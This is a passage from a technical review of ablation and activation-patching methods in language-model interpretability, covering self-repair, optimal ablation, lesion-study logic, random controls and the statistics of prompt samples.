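| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

There are 8 × 133 = 1,064 ways to pair a backup with another head. Conditional co-ablation ranks the backup above the other head in about 1,000 of these pairs, and single ablation does so in about 640. With so few backups, though, even an AUC of 0.94 leaves some other heads near the top of the list. Among the heads ranked at or above each backup, the share that are backups averages about 56 percent.

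The labels also favour this kind of method, because the original team identified the backups by removing the same three heads and looking for new direct effects. A score based on the change in each head's direct effect reaches an AUC of 0.97, although it requires knowing which two names to compare. The test therefore shows that the method can find known backups without being given the answer, but not that the list of backups is complete.

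Gong and colleagues checked whether any damage of similar size would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the harm their removal caused. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Rescaling could not explain the result, because the AUC rose to 0.98 when they held the rescaling factor fixed.

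In their set-up, removing the name movers lowered the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their ordinary outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backup heads had offset part of the removal's effect.

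The evidence from other settings is weaker. The score correlated positively with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on other groups of heads and other prompts, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12.

Freezing a head at its ordinary output shows that its response to the removal matters, but not why it responds. The head might help because it starts copying the name or because it no longer suppresses it, and freezing it would remove the help in either case.

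### The case against recruitment

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components already push against the signal in the ordinary run, and that deleting the signal removes this opposition. The model does not recruit anything after the ablation. This extends the idea of anti-erasure into a general explanation of self-repair. They point out that full deletion tests only one strength of intervention, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the intervention.

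They tested the claim on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 per model. In each model, the core consisted of one or two MLP neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict, measured as the gap between the logits for "true" and "false".

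Instead of deleting the core, they varied its signal. If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with the midpoint m, they set it to

a(λ) = m + λ · (a − a′)/2

The dose λ is 1 in the ordinary run. At 0 the neuron's activation is the same for the true and false statements, and at −1 it takes its value for the opposite statement. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, and a dose of one half on the true statement gives 5.

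A standard ablation also applies a dose on this scale, but the experimenter does not choose its size. Setting the example neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than an actual false statement would. Setting it to zero could be a mild dose for another pair of statements.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later directions contributed to the verdict. A direction here is a single neuron or a similarly small unit that always writes the same vector into the stream. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, under the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the correct verdict disappeared. They proposed that this contribution E follows a straight line:

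E(λ) = own + γ · λ

The term "own" is the part of a direction's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the direction's connection to the core. A direction with negative γ contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens, and is called a counterweight. One with positive γ passes the core's signal on, and is called a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions by their weights, choosing ones that promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsehood. The core could influence 81 of them, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Their claim that 68 of 81 directions follow their law is based on this slope test, which establishes that a direction responds to the core but doesn't establish that the response is a straight line.

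### How straight are the lines?

The evidence for the shape comes from doses the team held back. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then compared its predictions with the responses measured at ½ and −½. The typical prediction missed by about 9 percent of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve through the same three points would also have predicted the responses well. Ahmad and colleagues report that joining the measured points on either side of a missing dose predicted its response better than their fitted line did, and that a curve with a quadratic term did better still. The curvature was small, and allowing for it hardly changed the estimated slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

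The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statements. If a backup switched on at a different level for each statement, its average response could still change smoothly. The lines are therefore stronger evidence against a switch at one common threshold than against switches in general.

The weights provide further evidence. A direction tended to have a steeper slope when what it reads from the stream lined up more closely with the core's output vector, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This suggests that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. But the same alignment predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about equally well, so it is not specific to the slope.

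Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten of the heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them, including five backup name movers, fitted the law under a stricter test that also checked for strong curvature, and all seven had negative slopes. A negative name mover had the steepest slope by a factor of seven, which fits the idea of released opposition well.

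The other heads fit less neatly, because "counterweight" describes a slope, not what a component does in an ordinary run. One of the seven was the remaining name mover, a head that promotes the right name. Some of the counterweights in the true-or-false task also supported the right verdict before any intervention. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads together added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they were already helping.

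Apart from the check on GPT-2 small, the study covers one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to models writing longer text. Their theory also doesn't describe a component that has almost no connection to the core and becomes active only after an ablation. They write of this possibility that "nothing here rules it out".

### Telling the accounts apart

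An invented example shows what a graded test can settle. A component contributes 10 units to an answer's logit, but deleting it costs only 6. Three mechanisms could account for the missing 4 units:

- A standing opponent always cancels 40 percent of the component's signal.
- A switched backup does nothing until the signal falls below 3 units, then adds 4.
- A gradual backup adds 0.4 units for every unit of signal that is missing.

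The table shows how much the answer's logit falls, compared with the ordinary run, as the experimenter weakens the signal.

| Signal remaining | Loss with a standing opponent | Loss with a switched backup | Loss with a gradual backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Full deletion causes a drop of 6 in every case, so it cannot distinguish the mechanisms. Halving the signal causes a drop of 3 with a standing opponent and 5 with a switched backup. With the switched backup, the model also does better with a quarter of the signal than with half of it.

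But the standing opponent and the gradual backup change by the same amount at every dose. When the signal is s, the opponent contributes −0.4s and the backup contributes 4 − 0.4s, which differ only by a constant. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure the component in the undisturbed model, where the opponent contributes −4 and the backup contributes nothing.

In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the strongest counterweight in each of the four models opposed the right verdict in the ordinary run, so the case for released opposition is good for those directions. For counterweights that already supported the right verdict, "gradual backup" describes the measurements just as well. Self-repair probably has several causes, since there is some direct evidence for each of rescaling, released opposition and heads that contribute more after a removal. Their relative importance may well differ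 between tasks.

### What a null result limits

With any of these mechanisms, the loss after a removal is the component's contribution minus whatever the rest of the network makes up. A loss of zero could mean that the component contributed nothing, or that it contributed 10 units and the network made up all 10. The loss therefore measures only the net effect of that removal on that prompt, and doesn't show how much the component contributes when nothing is removed.

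The net effect of removing a component is what matters to an engineer who wants a smaller model. But it can mislead someone who wants to know where an answer came from, especially when the component contributed a lot, because later components then have more to compensate for. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation.

The direct effect alone is not an adequate measure of a component's importance. It misses most of what early layers contribute, because they work almost entirely through later ones, and it overstates the importance of a component whose output a later component always cancels. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a component whose removal is fully repaired has a single "true effect", since it could be called either irrelevant or important but compensated for.

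In the earlier example, skipping layer 20 lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.93 to 0.91. Layer 20 may have added very little, or it may have added a lot that later layers made up for when it was skipped. None of these studies measured self-repair after skipping a whole layer at every token, so the 70 percent found in Chinchilla can't be used to correct results like this one.

Self-repair can also make a model's computation look shallower than it is. Researchers who count only the layers whose individual removal changes the answer will miss layers that others compensate for. Csordás and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring how later layers change after skipping a layer, which would reveal a compensating layer even if the answer stayed the same.

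## Why can removing a layer destroy an answer that the layer did not compute?

Self-repair makes a removed layer look less important than it was, but removal can also exaggerate a layer's importance. Suppose that skipping layer 2 of the invented 32-layer model lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.93 to 0.04. This could happen even if layer 2 does not look up the capital. The later layers may have failed because their input no longer resembled anything they received in training. Layer 2 may also supply something that every prompt needs, including those that have nothing to do with France. Or the model may still work out "Paris" but fail to output it.

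### Missing information and false information

Replacing a component's output can harm a model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, which the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. If the original prompt is about France and the replacement comes from a prompt about Peru, later layers may process the question as one about Peru. If the replacement conflicts with information about France from other components, the combination may never have occurred in training, and later layers may respond to it incoherently.

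Setting a neuron to zero can also spoof later layers, because it can move the neuron past the value it takes for the opposite answer on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of Loss(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a constant a. The method, called optimal ablation, finds a by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it step by step.

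The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. A method that picks its replacement at random does the average damage of the values it picks, and none of those values does less damage than the optimal constant. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

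Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task where the model chooses between two names. They ablated one attention head or MLP at a time. The last column of the table gives the damage relative to optimal ablation for the median component, calculated from their ratios.

| Replacement | Information specific to the prompt | Information common to all the prompts | Relative damage |
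|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | 9.0 |
| Resample (output on a random prompt) | swapped for another prompt's | kept | 5.6 |
| Mean | removed | kept as an average | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual (same prompt, other names) | partly kept | kept | 1.1 |
| Optimal constant | removed | kept where it helps | 1.0 |

On this account, spoofing made up nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the median component. Zero ablation also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson used the counterfactual method's ranking as a reference because its replacements fit the rest of the prompt well. The rank correlation with it was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for the mean and resample methods, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

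But optimal ablation can also underestimate a component's importance. If every prompt asks for a city, the fitted constant can give later layers the information that the answer is a city, and the ablation will then fail to measure the component's role in providing it. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may also remain, because every possible value might convey something to the model. Their figures come from single heads and MLPs in a small model, so they cannot be used to correct results from skipping whole layers.

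### When the choice of replacement changes the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of disturbing factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They either added random noise to the landmark's embedding or swapped in another landmark. They then restored the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers to their original values and measured how much of the answer came back.

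GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped landmarks. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as a sign that the model retrieves facts around that layer. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small's name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the answer. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping a name reversed the two names' roles but kept this pattern. Noise made the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. They then restored the earlier heads that direct the name movers. This brought back the whole answer after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted something else that the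 name movers depend on.

They call this evidence tentative, and noise does not always exaggerate. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

Li and Janson repeated the factual experiment with an optimal constant in place of noise. They also restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. The largest recovery rose from 20.2 percent with noise to 42.6 percent with the constant, and came from layers 30 to 34. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 to 1.7 percent. The recovery was therefore concentrated in fewer layers than it had seemed to be with noise.

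In other cases the choice of replacement value hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of units selected for their response to grammar. Across grammatical phenomena, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five, the units' average output was almost exactly zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. Much of the best-known work on ablation used GPT-2, the model where the choice matters most.

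If two replacements are nearly identical, similar results from them are also weak evidence that either is harmless. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which removes weights from Gemma-3-1B, includes such a comparison. Replacing the weights with the average of their whole matrix gave almost the same result as setting them to zero, because that average was tiny. Replacing them with row or column averages changed the generated text more.

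A more direct check is to measure how unusual the altered residual stream is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this measurement for Gemma 3. After each intervention, the stream's length was between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original length, which is within the ordinary variation between prompts (0.90 to 1.11). Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.99, but 95 percent of ordinary pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 would still be unusual.

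Comparing two neighbouring tokens gives better evidence. Patching one token at layer 25 restored 24.3 percent of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next token restored none. The two patches disturbed the stream about equally, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the difference.

Skipping an early layer can change the stream much more than these patches did. Only a few layers have added to the stream by that point, so each contribution is a large share of the total.

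### What every task needs

An ablation can destroy the answer "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt by removing information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can also do so by removing the information that the text is in English or that it is a statement about a location.

Activation patching avoids this problem if the two prompts share such general features. For instance, copying activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" doesn't pick out components that only indicate that the answer should be a country, whereas zero ablation can.

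Some of this general work happens in the earliest layers. Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects they found in GPT-2 XL's first three layers, because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that the bottom two layers of a model built like GPT-2 small convert the identity of the current token into a different format that later layers use. If an experimenter skips such a layer, later layers may be unable to identify the current token, and the model will then fail at capitals, arithmetic and grammar alike.

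Later layers also do general work that isn't specific to one answer. According to the same study, about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it received, and the layer applies this function whatever the model is about to predict. The study's interpretation is that this part keeps the stream organized so that many kinds of information can share it. Skipping a layer removes this part along with anything the layer contributed to the particular answer.

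The choice of score can help separate the two. Suppose a head raises every name's logit by 3. With the head in place, "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" has a logit of 9, and all other tokens together contribute as much to the softmax as a single token with a logit of 10. Removing the head lowers both names' logits by 3.

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference | Probability of "Mary" |
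|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Without the head | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.27 |

The head contributed nothing to the choice of Mary, since the logit difference between the names has not changed. It only made names in general more likely, so it seems crucial to choosing Mary if we judge by probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation can also help. If only zero ablation ruins an answer, the model probably either needed the layer's constant contribution or was disrupted by its absence. But this comparison is not always practical. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, the feasible forms of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

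The more obvious safeguard is to test other tasks. Li and Subramani measure both whether a task needs certain components and whether those components are specific to that task.

Removal can also help a model by eliminating interference. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model kept 70 percent of its accuracy when the experimenters set all heads to zero except a comparison set. Yet setting only the comparison set to zero lowered accuracy by just 6 percent. The study suggests that such results can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that were interfering.

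### Right answers that the model never gives

A model that writes out its reasoning must eventually stop and commit to an answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, tested whether pruning damages a model's ability to do this more than it damages the reasoning. They pruned by setting individual weights throughout the model to zero and kept every layer in place, so their results do not directly measure the effect of removing layers.

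They pruned several reasoning models and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per solution. A solution counted as correct only if the model finished its reasoning and gave the right answer. The table covers difficult MATH-500 problems that each model had solved before pruning. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| Model | Weights removed (%) | Correct (%) | Never finished (%) | Finished with a wrong answer (%) |
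|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50 | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60 | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50 | 89.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60 | 74.3 | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50 | 79.3 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60 | 63.6 | 29.8 | 6.6 |

At 60 percent, the models failed to finish much more often than at 50 percent, but they gave hardly any more wrong answers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 93.5 percent of the finished answers were still correct. Selection may explain part of this, since a damaged model is probably more likely to finish the problems that are easy for it.

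Nguyen and colleagues therefore searched the unfinished solutions for the right answer, looking for phrases such as "thus the answer". After 60 percent of the weights were removed, the right answer appeared in 41.4 percent of the unfinished solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model and 39.2 percent of those from the larger one. It typically appeared after about 2,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the way through. The models then kept checking, correcting or repeating themselves until they reached the token limit.

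A higher token limit rarely improved accuracy. On AIME-25, a set of competition math problems, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished solutions from 42.5 to 12.5 percent for the smaller Qwen model with half its weights removed, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

The researchers also gave the pruned models complete solutions written by the original model. With 60 percent of its weights removed, the 7-billion-parameter model assigned the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above 0.92 at the point where the original had stopped. So it could still recognize a suitable place to stop, but it seldom reached one in its own writing. After it repeated an earlier paragraph, the next paragraph was also a repetition 33 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the original model. With 70 percent removed, the marker's probability fell to about 0.04, which suggests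 that the model could largely no longer recognize when to stop.

Failure to stop explains only part of the lost accuracy, because most of the unfinished solutions did not contain the right answer. If the 41.4 percent figure also holds for the problems in the table, about 7 of the 22 percentage points that the smaller Qwen model lost came from unfinished solutions that contained the right answer.

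Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair the fault by adding a vector to the stream to make the model more likely to finish. For the 14-billion-parameter model with 60 percent of its weights removed, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 44.0 to 47.1 percent, still far below the original 71.9. Many solutions remained unfinished, so this gain probably understates how much accuracy the model lost by failing to finish. The researchers accept that heavier pruning destroys some ability outright.

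Removing whole layers can also cause repetition, as it did in s1.1-7B, but some of the damage must have other causes. For example, a failure to stop cannot explain the damage in Shrestha and colleagues' one-token arithmetic test.

### What lesion studies can establish

Neuroscientists have long tried to learn what parts of the brain do by studying what animals or patients can no longer do after damage. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, applied this approach to a neural network that guides a metal loop along a wire. They set groups of neurons near the output to zero, found that each kind of group shifted the movement in a consistent direction, and concluded that the network had clear localization of function. But removing a group that pushes the loop to the left will shift the movement to the right however the network decided where to go, so the experiment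 measured each group's effect on the movement without showing how the network computed it.

Lesion researchers have developed a stricter test for such claims than the single dissociation, in which damage harms task X but not task Y. A single dissociation doesn't show that the damaged part does X, because X may simply be more demanding. Suppose mathematics and trivia both rely on one general resource, which has a level of 10 in the intact system. Mathematics needs a level of 8 and trivia needs 4. Damage that lowers the resource to 6 will cause failures in mathematics but not trivia, even if the damaged part does nothing specific to mathematics.

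A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the opposite effect, harming Y but not X. A single shared resource cannot produce this result. In the example, any damage that lowers the level below 4 also lowers it below 8, so damage that destroys trivia would always destroy mathematics too.

Nepal and colleagues' result for layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B is a single dissociation between mathematics and trivia. A double dissociation would also require a layer whose removal ruins a look-up task and leaves mathematics intact. Song and colleagues' finding that key look-ups depended on the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B does not meet this requirement, because a model without its very first layers cannot write out mathematics either.

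Even then, the researcher would not know how the model performs either task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, removed them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

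| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| No game started | 1,560 |
| One or two games failed to start | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the chip shows a double dissociation. By the usual reasoning, it would contain a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor.

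Engineers know that the chip contains neither. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games use them in different ways. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialization "grossly misleading". The double dissociation shows that the games depend on different transistors, but it provides no information about adders, registers or the order in which the chip executes instructions.

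The chip should be an easier case than a language model. It has few parts, and the experimenters could remove each one cleanly and compare their conclusions with a known design. But a processor is not a language model, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from chips to brains.

They also argue that the lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of starting a whole game. Single-digit arithmetic is a step in this direction for language models, because it requires far fewer abilities than writing out a solution does.

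### Is the damage worse than equal damage elsewhere?

If a chip starts Donkey Kong with a certain transistor and never without it, the game depends on that transistor. Removing a layer from a language model can show the same kind of dependence, which observing that the layer is active while the model answers could not. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions reveal the causal effect of removing a part, but they object to treating such a dependence as an explanation of how the system works.

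Enough damage almost anywhere will break a model, so an experimenter needs a comparison to show that the model depends on a particular layer. One such comparison is a matched random control, which applies a similar amount of damage to parts chosen at random.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads selected for their effect on GSM8K lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on that test by 41 percent with zero ablation and 36 percent with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by 1 percent. Removing five random heads lowered performance on GSM8K by about 6 percent, though this figure varied widely between draws, and on HellaSwag and MMLU by less than 1 percent. Random damage thus seems to hurt written mathematics somewhat more than multiple-choice questions. This difference explains only a small part of the 41 percent,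 so the selected heads matter for some further reason.

The study of grammatical agreement found a much smaller difference between ablating selected units and ablating random ones. Mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88 percent on average, while ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 percent, almost three quarters as much. Without this control, the whole drop might have seemed to come from units specialized for grammar.

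A control should match the original damage in more than the number of parts, because five random heads may sit at other depths or have much smaller outputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares each ablation with other disturbances of the same size at the same place. For a language model, one could build such a control as follows:

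skipping the layer: h′ = h − c

matched control: h″ = h + ‖c‖ · u

Here h is the stream after the layer, c is the layer's contribution and u is a random direction of length 1. Skipping the layer and applying the control move the stream by the same distance. If skipping the layer lowers accuracy from 80 to 50 percent and the control lowers it to 60, a disturbance of that size accounts for up to 20 of the 30 lost points.

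The control is imperfect because later layers may be less sensitive to a random direction than to the directions that trained layers write in. It also cannot distinguish a layer that computes the answer from one that supplies something every task needs, since removing either could do more harm than random damage.

Controls can also reveal a dependence that a simple ablation missed. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity such as a subtotal from the stream, and then delete the direction the probe used. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that a newly trained probe could still recover the quantity in every case tested. Because the information was still in the layer, the change in accuracy, whether large or negligible, could not show whether the model needed it. Jiang instead removed directions repeatedly until a linear probe could no longer find the quantity,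 and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Representations that had seemed to have no effect turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task.

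## What can one prompt show about how a model works in general?

In the earlier invented example, "Paris" stayed the most probable continuation of "The capital of France is" when the experimenter skipped layer 20. Repeating the test would give the same result, apart from rounding, because the model's probabilities for a fixed prompt don't vary by chance. The experimenter therefore knows the effect of skipping layer 20 on this prompt, but not on any other.

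A result from one prompt can still disprove a claim about all prompts, though it can't prove one. If skipping layer 2 destroys the answer to one prompt, it is false that the model never needs layer 2 under this kind of removal. If the model still gives the answer without layer 20, it doesn't need layer 20 for every question about a capital.

### How much harm could ten prompts miss?

Suppose that skipping a layer changes the top token on a share p of all prompts of some kind. A random prompt escapes this harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent random prompts all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. If an experimenter tests n prompts and sees no harm, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

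(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts tested, none harmed | Largest share that skipping could plausibly still harm (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 59 | 5 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

One result, whether harmless or harmful, shows very little about how often skipping a layer does harm. By the same reasoning as for a harmless result, a harmful one shows only that skipping the layer harms at least 5 percent of such prompts.

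Csordás and colleagues ran most of their layer-skipping experiments on ten GSM8K problems. Even if those ten were a random sample, an effect that appeared in none of them could still occur in about a quarter of such problems. They took the largest effect across prompts, which helps to catch a rare effect only if a prompt in the sample shows it.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt sampled, and only if the sample is random. Researchers pick "The capital of France is" knowing that almost any model can complete it, so it is not a random choice even among questions about capitals. A model may have more than one way to retrieve such a familiar fact, so removing a layer may affect its answer less than it would for the capital of Mongolia.

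### Ten wordings of one question

Rewording the question enlarges the sample, but prompts such as "France's capital city is" and "The French capital is called" all test the same fact. If the model handles that fact the same way each time, ten wordings provide little more information than one.

Survey statisticians handle such clusters by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

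Here m is the number of wordings per fact, and r is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same fact. Suppose a test uses 100 prompts, made up of ten facts in ten wordings each. If r is 0, the prompts are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and a clean result gives a bound of 3 percent. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 18, and the bound rises to roughly 15 percent. If r is 1, they are equivalent to ten, and the bound is 26 percent.

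Prompts can also form clusters because they share a template, a sentence with slots for different words. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit behind each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small set of components and connections thought to carry out a behaviour. The task was subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. The template also affected which circuits they found in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks.

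A test that puts a thousand nouns into one template covers many nouns but only one sentence structure. A researcher has to vary both to support a claim about agreement in general.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the prompts did. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. When they drew new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for circuits again, the average overlap was 0.561. When they reworded the prompts, it was 0.799. For two circuits of 100 edges each, these values correspond to sharing about 72 and 89 edges.

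This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but the averages don't cover the same tasks. Wu and colleagues report two clearly separate groups on the agreement task, whose prompts Méloux and colleagues did not reword. A circuit averaged over many templates may also stay fairly stable even if each template relies on different edges.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.90 on each of 100 prompts. Skipping layer A lowers this to 0.10 on two prompts and has no effect on the other 98. Skipping layer B lowers it to 0.884 on every prompt. The average is 0.884 in both cases, although two prompts depend heavily on layer A and none depends heavily on layer B. Effects can also cancel completely in the average if a layer helps on half of the prompts and interferes equally on the other half.

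Real effects vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt and found that the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. An edge with an average effect of 1.0 could easily have an effect of 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another. With that much variation, an experimenter needs 25 independent prompts to estimate the average with a standard error of 10 percent. For larger models, researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which is much faster. With one common gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take more than 100 prompts.

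A published circuit can work well on average and still fail on particular inputs, and the average doesn't reveal which ones. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. The circuit for choosing between two names failed on a significant fraction of prompts, and it did worst when the object given was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The circuit for completing a sentence with a later year showed no similar weakness.

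An extreme result on one prompt can also come from the way the score works. Researchers often measure faithfulness by how much of the model's response a circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = response of the circuit / response of the full model

The response is the change in the output when one word changes, for example from "book" to "books". Faithfulness is the circuit's response divided by the model's. If the model's response is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, the faithfulness is 0.9. If the model's response is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, the faithfulness is 6, although the difference is again 0.05. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores came from prompts where the model itself barely responded. On one prompt, the score was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1 with a circuit of 31 edges, but about 80 away with a larger circuit. A study of a single prompt should therefore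 report the absolute difference as well as the ratio.

### Do the same parts matter from prompt to prompt?

Li and Subramani propose two requirements for a circuit meant to describe a whole task. It should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on different prompts of the task, and specific, meaning that those parts matter more for this task than for others.

They tested both on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, choosing between two names, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10 percent of parts with the largest estimated effects as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

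They measured consistency as reuse, which is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts. For specificity, they calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

where both losses are on the same task. They did all this once with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and once with individual MLP neurons, using two discovery methods called EAP-IG and RelP.

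| Parts | Method | Median reuse (%) | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

The components in a task's circuit recurred from prompt to prompt, and on most tasks removing them did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. Without the comparison between tasks, the components would have looked like a mechanism specific to addition or to answering science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. These shared components probably do general work that most prompts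 need.

High reuse can arise even if the choice of components is not stable across prompts. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 93 percent of the average EAP-IG circuit. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLPs among its 234 components, and a 10 percent circuit has room for 23 components. If the method picked 23 of the 26 MLPs at random for each prompt, every MLP would appear in about 88 percent of the circuits. All 26 would enter the task circuit, so reuse would be 100 percent.

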